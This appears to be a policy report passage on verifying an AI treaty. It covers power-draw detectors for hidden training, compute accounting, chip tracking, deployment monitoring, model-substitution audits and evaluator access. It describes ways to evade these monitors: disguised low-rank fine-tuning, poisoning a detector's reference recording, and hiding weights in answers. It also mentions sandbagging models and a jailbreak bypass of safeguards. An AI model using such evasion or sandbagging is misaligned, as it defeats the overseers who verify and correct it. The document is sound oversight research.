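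A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings. A state could replay earlier readings from lawful work while its chips trained a model. The results therefore hold only for chips with tamper-resistant counters and a secure channel to the verifier, which hardware engineers would have to develop.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by using a sensor that the verifier could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample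 in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. For three of the four, it caught at least 99 per cent of the training. The exception was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights and so has a very short optimiser update. The detection probability for this disguise was somewhere between 48 and 88 per cent. A separate rule based on the brief dip in power raised it to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, and it might not catch a new one.

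Rahman and Tajdari's worst detection result also came from diluted low-rank adaptation. This is a problem for a treaty that limits post-training, because the fine-tuning that is hardest to detect also needs the fewest chips.

A later experiment gives some reason for caution about the 97 per cent figure. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The classifier trained on disguised workloads flagged every window of lawful prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. A verifier could not have told from the classifiers themselves which mistake to expect.

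### A detector built only from permitted work

The same study tested a detector that needs no examples of cheating. The detector learned from recordings of declared work and flagged anything that looked different. In principle, this makes evasion harder because hidden training has to closely resemble the declared work, not merely look unlike training.

The study recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the test day, the operator hid 188 complete episodes of training within its inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

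This test was fairly easy in some respects. The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and generated text for only about 28 minutes. In every episode, training and inference took turns on the chip, and nobody adapted the training to the detector.

The detector's accuracy also depends on its reference recording, which has to come from the operator's own chips. If inspectors forget to record a lawful kind of work, the failure is obvious. When the reference didn't include idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip sat idle.

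Corrupting the reference is much more dangerous because the detector can then fail without any visible sign. The detector's alarm threshold came from 340 five-second windows, a little under half an hour of recording. Adding 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Testing it on known training would not have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training.

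Inspectors would therefore have to ensure that no training takes place during the reference recording. They would also need to record several sessions, because comparison with a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. A commercial data centre that serves many models under changing loads would need a much larger reference, and the study did not test how much more work the recording would take. An alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might be innocent.

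### One meter for a whole building

Putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of devices. Kimpson and colleagues examined a cheaper arrangement, a single power meter on a data centre's supply. Real measurements at this scale are proprietary, so they simulated a facility in which either a large training run or inference took 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power and several smaller jobs shared the rest. They based the training signal on published measurements but had to construct the inference signal themselves.

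Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training, which drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. In the simulation, a simple search for one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. The detector instead uses a tracking method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices, measures the strength of each frequency in every slice, and finds the strongest path that changes frequency slowly. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal.

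The meter can be modest, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second smooths out the rhythm and misses about two-thirds of training runs.

The simulation also included eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Only an extremely irregular training schedule, which Kimpson and colleagues tested in two versions, hid more than a quarter of the windows. The stronger version hid 73 per cent, but weak evidence can add up over the 288 windows in a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, a cumulative test caught 44 per cent of the runs using this version within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Within six hours, it caught every run using the weaker version. In 25 of the 200 runs using the stronger version,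 however, the evidence did not build up, so longer monitoring would not have helped.

Irregular training also needs more compute to reach the same result. In experiments with a language model of 30 million weights, the version of this training that was harder to detect needed 93 per cent more, and the other needed 267 per cent more. With 93 per cent more compute, a run that normally takes 10,000 chips 29 days would take 56, which would give inspectors almost four more weeks to notice it. A determined state might well accept that delay. The increase in compute could also be smaller for frontier models, or for a schedule that nobody has tried yet.

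The simulation assumes that the rhythm reaches the meter. Data centres sometimes smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, and enough energy storage would flatten the signal completely. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the storage and the chips. False alarms could also occur, because large batches of lawful inference and a chip's own power management can both produce a regular rhythm. If a treaty allowed small training runs, the detector would find those too but would not show their size.

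Nobody has yet tested the method on a real multi-chip facility. Kimpson and colleagues plan to but lack the equipment. A single chip is a poor substitute because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts. Detection should be easier on a large cluster, as Rahman and Tajdari's results with eight chips suggest, but a real building also has cooling systems, power converters and thousands of unrelated jobs behind the same meter.

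### Adding up the chip-hours

Compliance with a compute cap depends on how much training took place, which none of these detectors measures. Compute accounting instead checks whether the known chips had enough capacity left for a violation after the work that the verifier has confirmed.

Take a site with the 10,000 chips of the earlier examples, running for 30 days:

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

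Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so the site can perform about 10^25 FLOP in the month. If the verifier confirms 95 per cent of the chip-hours, 360,000 remain unconfirmed, enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft treaty and five times its cap on post-training for older models.

Twenty such sites would together have about 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, ten times the 10^24 cap, but an inspector who judged each site separately might clear all twenty. To keep the combined total below 10^24 FLOP for a single month, the verifier would have to confirm 99.5 per cent of the chip-hours at every site, and a violator could still accumulate unaccounted-for computation over several months. In practice, the violator would also have to combine many short periods of computing time into one useful run, which is difficult and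 wastes some of that time.

The power detectors may not help much with a remainder this small. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden run used at least 20 per cent of the AI power, compared with 5 per cent in this example.

Confirming the chip-hours is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because chips rarely work at full speed. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. One of their proposals is to assume that the operator worked efficiently:

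chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation).

Suppose the operator declares 10^25 FLOP for the month and says that its chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation. If they really reached 50 per cent, the declared work took only 24 days, leaving six days, or 1.44 million chip-hours, in which the operator could perform another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the verifier assumes 50 per cent and the chips really reached only 40, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help inefficient operators improve, perhaps with financial compensation, although a state might not want foreign engineers to tune its best software.

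### What a power meter can rule out

A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, since every operation takes some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well this works against an operator trying to mislead the verifier. They assumed that the meter is perfect and that the operator really did the work it declared.

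The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, the chip's voltage and how far the data has to travel. On an Nvidia A100, operations in a common 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to accept any energy total that an honest operator could have reached at the high end of this range. A dishonest operator can do its declared work at the low end and spend the difference on something else. Energy alone therefore limits the hidden work to

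hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E_spare] ÷ r_hidden,

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and E_spare is uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else. The cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 picojoules in a coarser 8-bit format, so each declared operation could provide cover for about two hidden ones. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

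With only the meter and a check on the number format of the declared work, the worst case was hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's peak capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the A100's peak speed is twice as high in the 8-bit format. A real operator might not be able to reach this upper bound. In a demonstration, however, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of peak capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

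The bound shrinks as the verifier learns more. The last column below applies the single-chip percentages to 10,000 chips over 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. It is only a rough illustration, since nobody has derived the bound for a whole facility.

| What the verifier has established (each row adds to those above) | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of peak capacity | Operations in 30 days on 10,000 chips |
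|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 116% | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 7.1% | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The chip stayed loaded and ready throughout | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The improvement to 34 per cent depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside sensor can yet measure reliably. If the clock speed is unknown, the bound stays near 100 per cent. The third row relies on an assumption about the violator that the verifier cannot check. The assumption is made because the operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications by zero, which would be useless for training a model.

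Even in the most favourable row, more than 10^24 operations could go undetected in a month. Power meters alone would therefore be too imprecise to enforce the cap in MIRI's draft at a site of this size. They would be more useful for a cap of 10^26, which the same site could not reach in three months even in the worst case.

### Chips outside the known data centres

Compute accounting works only for chips that the verifier knows about, so the verifier also has to look for hidden ones. Satellite images and electricity records are more helpful for finding large sites than small ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart calculated that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At the same power per chip, 100,000 chips in one place would draw about 120 megawatts, which would be much harder to conceal.

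The smaller cluster would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and over 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. Chips were also doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and at that rate a cluster with the same computing power would need only 2.3 megawatts two years later. Scher and Thiergart concluded that a state could probably hide 5,000 chips if it could get them. This is a judgement, like the estimates behind MIRI's draft treaty, and not the result of an exercise in which one team hid a cluster and another searched for it.

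This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories made advanced AI chips when they wrote, and inspectors could track each new chip until it was destroyed. States would declare the chips already in use, inspectors would count them, and cameras would then make sure none were removed. Tracking also means inspectors don't have to search thousands of ordinary data centres, some of which run classified government networks.

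Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips instead of all of them. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them, or one in 200, to another site. The chance that 460 random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.995^460, or about 90 per cent. The inspectors would also need to see broken chips, because otherwise the state could report the missing ones as scrap.

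Random checks cannot find a chip that was never on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. If the first count missed 1 per cent of those shipments, about 40,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At the speed used in the other examples, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week. An accurate starting count therefore matters at least as much as good tracking afterwards, and it gets harder to achieve with each year of unregistered sales.

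Chips could also report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to requests from several servers in known places, and the servers would time each round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. This would reveal only the chip's general location and require no visit. But if the operator extracted the chip's secret signing key, another device could send the replies while the chip ran elsewhere.

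Baker and colleagues list further sources of evidence that are easier to evade, including financial audits and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. They also note that the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities during construction to make sure that the design contains no hidden rooms. The same check could reveal space for an undeclared cluster inside a declared data centre. Each of these measures makes concealment harder even if it finds nothing. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee might reveal the project.

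### Training spread over many sites

A violator could spread its chips across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, though it had a fast private network and did not need to conceal the training. Researchers have since reduced how much data distant sites need to exchange, partly by letting them synchronise less often.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 sites. They suppose that the division might make a run 30 per cent more expensive, which a state could easily afford. At the speed used earlier, the 20 sites together would complete 10^25 FLOP in just under four days, including the extra 30 per cent. Each would draw only about 6 megawatts. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, one site alone could exceed it in six days.

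Distributed training thus forces a verifier to monitor much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart say monitoring would be relatively easy if only the world's 50 largest data centres mattered, but they expect many more to matter. More sites mean more inspectors and cameras, and more disputes over access to military buildings.

For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a very slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send text answers to customers, but far too slow for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. This limit would also make the unverified chip-hours at declared sites much harder to combine. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only minor changes to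 existing technology.

The limit would not address hidden sites or people who pooled large numbers of gaming chips, as cryptocurrency miners have done. Registering every gaming computer would seriously intrude on privacy. If such pooling ever became practical for frontier training, Scher and Thiergart would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to discover it.

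## Deployed models and the limits of a single test before release

A complete account of a state's training runs would not show how the state uses the resulting models. Deployment limits govern that use, for example by barring a developer from releasing a model before a regulator approves it, or by restricting the model to certain users. A state could break either limit with a lawfully trained model that passed every test.

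### Five limits and one day of testing

The table takes five deployment limits and compares what evaluators could learn about each by testing the model on one day before release.

| Limit | What the test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No release before approval | Whether the model meets the standard for approval | Whether anyone outside already has access, and whether the developer later releases a different version |
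| Only certain users | Nothing | Who holds accounts, and who reaches the model through someone else's software |
| Model safeguards stay on | How well they resisted the testers' attacks that day | Whether they are still on, and whether they resist new attacks |
| A cap on running copies | How much computing one copy needs | How many copies are running, and where |
| No use inside the company for AI research | Whether the model seems able to do such research | Whether staff use it for that |

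The test is most useful for the first limit, since approval depends on the test. It would settle the last limit only if the model were incapable of AI research, and a low score is weak evidence of that. The cap on copies also needs a better unit than the number of copies. One copy, loaded onto a group of chips, can answer many users at once, so a treaty would probably have to limit chip-hours or the amount of text produced. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring all running copies critical to many policy goals, but difficult, because the verifier has to know about every copy first.

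### How a model changes after its test

A model's measured ability can rise after the evaluators have finished. The developer can release a new version, as happened when a newer version of Claude Mythos solved UK AISI's Cooling Tower after its predecessor had failed. The developer can also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities in UK AISI's audit game. Either the developer or its customers can give the model better tools or let it reason for longer. Better tools and longer reasoning don't change the weights, so a verifier who compared the served weights with the tested ones would find an exact match.

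Model safeguards can also change without any change to the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and they share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If the two have identical weights, as that description suggests, a verifier could not tell the restricted product from the public one by checking the weights alone and would have to check the classifiers as well.

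Evidence about model safeguards can also go out of date within days. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI and others together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the government restricted the model because it had learned of a narrower bypass found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users of the July version complained of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

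The two sides never agreed on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. The industry has no agreed measure of severity, and Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A treaty that required effective model safeguards would need a similar measure of severity, because testers will probably find a way around any safeguard.

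Other changes are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that sell access to Kimi K2, a Chinese model. On rough measures of how the model used software tools, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference copy. The paper also describes a fault in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely next word. The fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, yet it went undetected for weeks. An inspector who visited once a year would be unlikely to notice a less conspicuous, deliberate change.

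### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That included access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

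Lawyers were unsure what the Commerce Department could legally restrict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished between controlling the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. A rule on weights would hardly affect customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and a verifier would check which employees can reach them. Under a rule on outputs, the verifier would test whether the classifiers work. Under a rule on access, it would need to know who the users are. Commerce chose the broadest option and treated remote use as an export, although it had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not one. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, objects that a user who receives only answers never sees the underlying technology.

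Outsiders could time the shutdown to within about two minutes. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error. That was four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

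This evidence was clear only because Anthropic did more than the letter required. If it had cut off only foreign nationals, a script like Willison's would have shown only what happened to one account. A verifier would have needed test accounts in the names of people from many countries, or Anthropic's customer records.

The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and around 200 organisations had access. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos told Bloomberg that they still had it, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency learned that it would not get the access it had expected, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The public learned about this gap because the two customers spoke to a journalist.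 A treaty that listed models by name would leave the same gap for earlier or renamed versions.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. For the next four days, the United States had an "only certain users" rule, and a verifier would have needed both the current list and the login records to check it. Login records can miss indirect use, since an office program may send requests to a model without its users knowing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such connections and to record when access ended and which model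 replaced it. Such records could help a verifier because a developer that lied about the cut-off date would need many customers to keep the same false record.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Only the reporting duty is specific enough for an inspector to compare with records, and it covers only activity that Anthropic notices.

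### Questioning the public service

Willison's script could show whether a service was on, but not which model was answering. *API-TAIL*, a method published in October 2026, is designed to detect when a company advertises one model but quietly uses a cheaper one for some requests. The auditor sees only the text the service returns, but needs its own copy of the advertised model's weights.

Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which makes its answers differ. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The auditor first runs every answer through its own copy of the model and calculates a score:

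z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

"Surprise" measures how unlikely the model was to choose the answer's tokens. The auditor then finds the one temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If an honest model's scores followed a normal curve, about one answer in 740 would score that high. The actual alarm threshold comes from running the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

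*API-TAIL* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 honest services that offered either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit of that size cost less than $0.16 in fees. Two older methods, given the same allowance for honest settings, never detected the main substitutes.

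The method performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen. Under ordinary user settings, it detected this substitute 69 per cent of the time when the answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. This matters for a treaty because a violator would probably use a close relative of the approved model, such as a newer version or a fine-tuned copy. A verifier that tested the worst-performing honest service every week would also wrongly flag it three or four times a year.

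An operator can also treat inspectors differently from customers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which audits companies that resell access to models, warns that a reseller may recognise some test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, so its questions should be hard to spot. But a test of model safeguards has to include dangerous requests, which are easier to recognise.

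Some substitution of one model for another is lawful. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. An auditor who ignored those notices could wrongly accuse the company of unlawful substitution.

### Monitoring with the operator's help

A verifier with access to the operator's records and buildings could check much more. A system assembled from the published proposals would work roughly like this:

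1. The verifier confirms that the weights and classifiers on the serving chips match the tested ones, using the commitments described earlier.
2. The operator logs every prompt and answer, with the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices), and gives the verifier hashes of the logs.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random, and a trusted cluster re-computes the answers.
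4. The verifier compares the logged work with power readings and other signs of activity, in case the operator has left something out.
5. The operator reports incidents such as successful jailbreaks, and the verifier compares these reports with what customers and researchers have found.
6. Physical and network security keeps the weights inside the facility, so that nobody can run unmonitored copies elsewhere.

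Karvonen and colleagues tested the re-computation in the third step. As in training, rounding differences make exact repetition rare. In one experiment they cite, a model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to always output the most probable token. In their method, the operator and the verifier use the same random seed. For each token, the verifier computes which one it would have chosen and measures how far the operator's choice fell short of it. When the operator is honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

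This was enough to recognise a model that the operator had compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. The method distinguished it from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. A slight change in sampling temperature was detectable within a few thousand tokens on one small model, but on a larger one it was hard to distinguish from the rounding differences between two types of Nvidia chip.

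Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares short fingerprints of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to recognise the compressed model. But an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and submit matching fingerprints. The fingerprints would prove that the declared model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it.

Re-computation takes fairly little computing power because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens together, often three to five times faster than the operator generated them. Checking 1 per cent of answers would therefore take about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computing that the operator used to generate all of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this kind of check to the sixth step, where someone might smuggle out weights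 hidden in a model's answers.

Random sampling works well for detecting violations that affect many users, but can miss rare ones. If an operator used a forbidden version for only one answer in 10,000, a thousand checks would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of those answers, and the verifier would need about 23,000 checks to reach 90 per cent. Re-computation identifies the model that answered, but not the person who asked or the purpose of the question.

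### Use inside the company

Customers, a cloud company and journalists supplied the outside evidence in June, but they cannot see how a developer uses its models internally. The developer may run versions it never releases and leave safeguards off. The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees from the first day, but neither Willison's script nor Amazon's notice could show whether those employees had stopped using the models. Some internal use presumably continued, since Anthropic spent the next two weeks building a new classifier for Fable 5 and had to test it.

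A ban on using a model for AI research is even harder to verify, because compliance depends on the purpose of each task. A request to make code run faster looks about the same whether the code belongs to an online shop or to the next training run. Inspectors would have to read the prompts and know the company's projects well enough to judge what each task was for.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models that refuse to help violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Fable 5 had a similar restriction when it first came out, and gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models. But that restriction applied to customers, and a developer that wanted to break a treaty could use a version without it.

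Staff are the remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A company that used a forbidden model throughout its research department would have to trust hundreds of people. A state could reduce the risk of exposure by giving the model only to a small team with security clearances.

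### Published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights without approval, a verifier can easily prove it, but neither the verifier nor the developer can take the weights back. There is then no single operator to inspect, because anyone with suitable chips can run as many copies as they can afford, remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, leave out the classifiers and give access to whomever they like.

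Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single H100 chip, since its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. *API-TAIL* examined 21 services that offered this model through one marketplace, but private copies would not appear in any marketplace. A few chips running a published model also fall far below the scale that Baker and colleagues' proposals cover. American export law has a similar gap because, as Harvard Law Review notes, it exempts software that is already widely available. A treaty could still limit how much declared data centres use such a model, but not how others use it.

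Publishing a model makes one check easier, because anyone can then obtain the reference copy that *API-TAIL* requires. For a closed model such as Fable 5, the comparison with the reference copy would have to take place at the developer's site or in a trusted cluster.

### Privacy, secrecy and the institutes' present work

Most monitoring inside a facility depends on records of what users asked. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it says this policy has real drawbacks. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors might also have access to these records, which could contain medical details, business plans or government work.

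Sampling would limit the privacy risk to users. If an operator had a billion logged answers and the verifier re-computed 23,000, each answer would have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of selection, and the trusted cluster could compare the texts without anyone reading them. That risk seems acceptable for checking which model is in use. Enforcing rules about users and purposes would intrude much more on privacy, because inspectors would need to know people's identities or read their prompts. Even then, a determined violator could use a friendly company as a front.

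Developers would also have secrets to protect. Usage logs show how many customers a company has and what they do, and an inspector who knew exactly how a classifier worked could tell others how to get around it. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power. If the verification system can also shut a model down, they recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. The June withdrawal had already raised this fear in Europe, where some lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

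The institutes do some of this work after release, mainly by repeating tests. CAISI tested both the old and the new model safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. UK AISI was still running cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 in July, a month after its release. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, submit new model safeguards for independent testing and provide computing capacity for government research. It has not promised to let anyone check that the served weights match the tested ones, re-compute answers or inspect usage logs. UK AISI and CAISI have most of the skills needed to probe a public service and judge a reported jailbreak. To monitor a model inside a foreign data centre, they would need security engineers and far more access.

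## Access agreements and what a verifier would need to see

An outside tester can establish only what its access allows. Until recently, developers decided how much to show the AI institutes. In September 2026 the US government intervened in that decision, and UK AISI temporarily lost early access to some of the most important American models.

### What each kind of access can establish

Two papers from January 2026 classify the access that testers may receive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers audits of whole companies. Both distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's raw reasoning as black-box, while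 Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. An agreement that promised "grey-box access" without defining it could therefore cause a dispute before the first test. The table below avoids these terms and lists what the tester gets.

| What the tester gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | That the model can do a task, if it succeeds | Whether a failure is genuine |
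| Raw reasoning and probabilities | Whether a failure looks like refusal or inability; more precise scores | Abilities that the model never shows |
| Fine-tuning | What the model can do after some further training | Whether this is the model in use |
| Weights and internals | Some hidden abilities; whether the weights match a committed file | How the developer produced the weights |
| Training data, code and logs | What the model learned from, and whether the declared run is plausible | Runs that the logs omit |
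| Chips, buildings and staff | Whether known sites had room for an undeclared run | Sites that nobody has found |

Even when a tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers, the test results depend heavily on which version of the model the tester receives. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. To help testers measure that ability, a developer can supply a version that it never trained to refuse requests, or switch off the classifiers that block dangerous ones.

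Probabilities make rare answers much easier to study. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only answers needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it once. If the developer also reveals how likely the model was to choose any given token, the tester can take the dangerous answer and calculate

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

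where each p is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it. This takes a single pass through the model. The shortcut works only for a text the tester already has, so it is less useful for tasks such as hacking a network, which a model can complete in countless ways.

Fine-tuning restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in UK AISI's audit game. Charnock and colleagues say companies have sometimes let outsiders fine-tune their models, but full access to internals is rarer. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for those methods came from models with public weights.

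Information about training data helps a tester interpret a low score. For example, a low score on a biology test would be more believable if the developer could show that it had removed nearly everything about pathogens. At the least revealing level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer lists the topics and sources it excluded. At a more revealing level, it says how much dangerous material got past its filters, and at the most revealing, it lets testers query the data under supervision. A treaty verifier would also need the training logs, because the schemes for checking that a model's weights came from a declared training run depend on them.

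Testers also need time. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Less than a week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

### From a short test to "treaty-grade" assurance

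Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe the highest level as "treaty-grade".

| Level | Typical length | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
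| AAL-3 | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Evasion methods that well-funded designers had not foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

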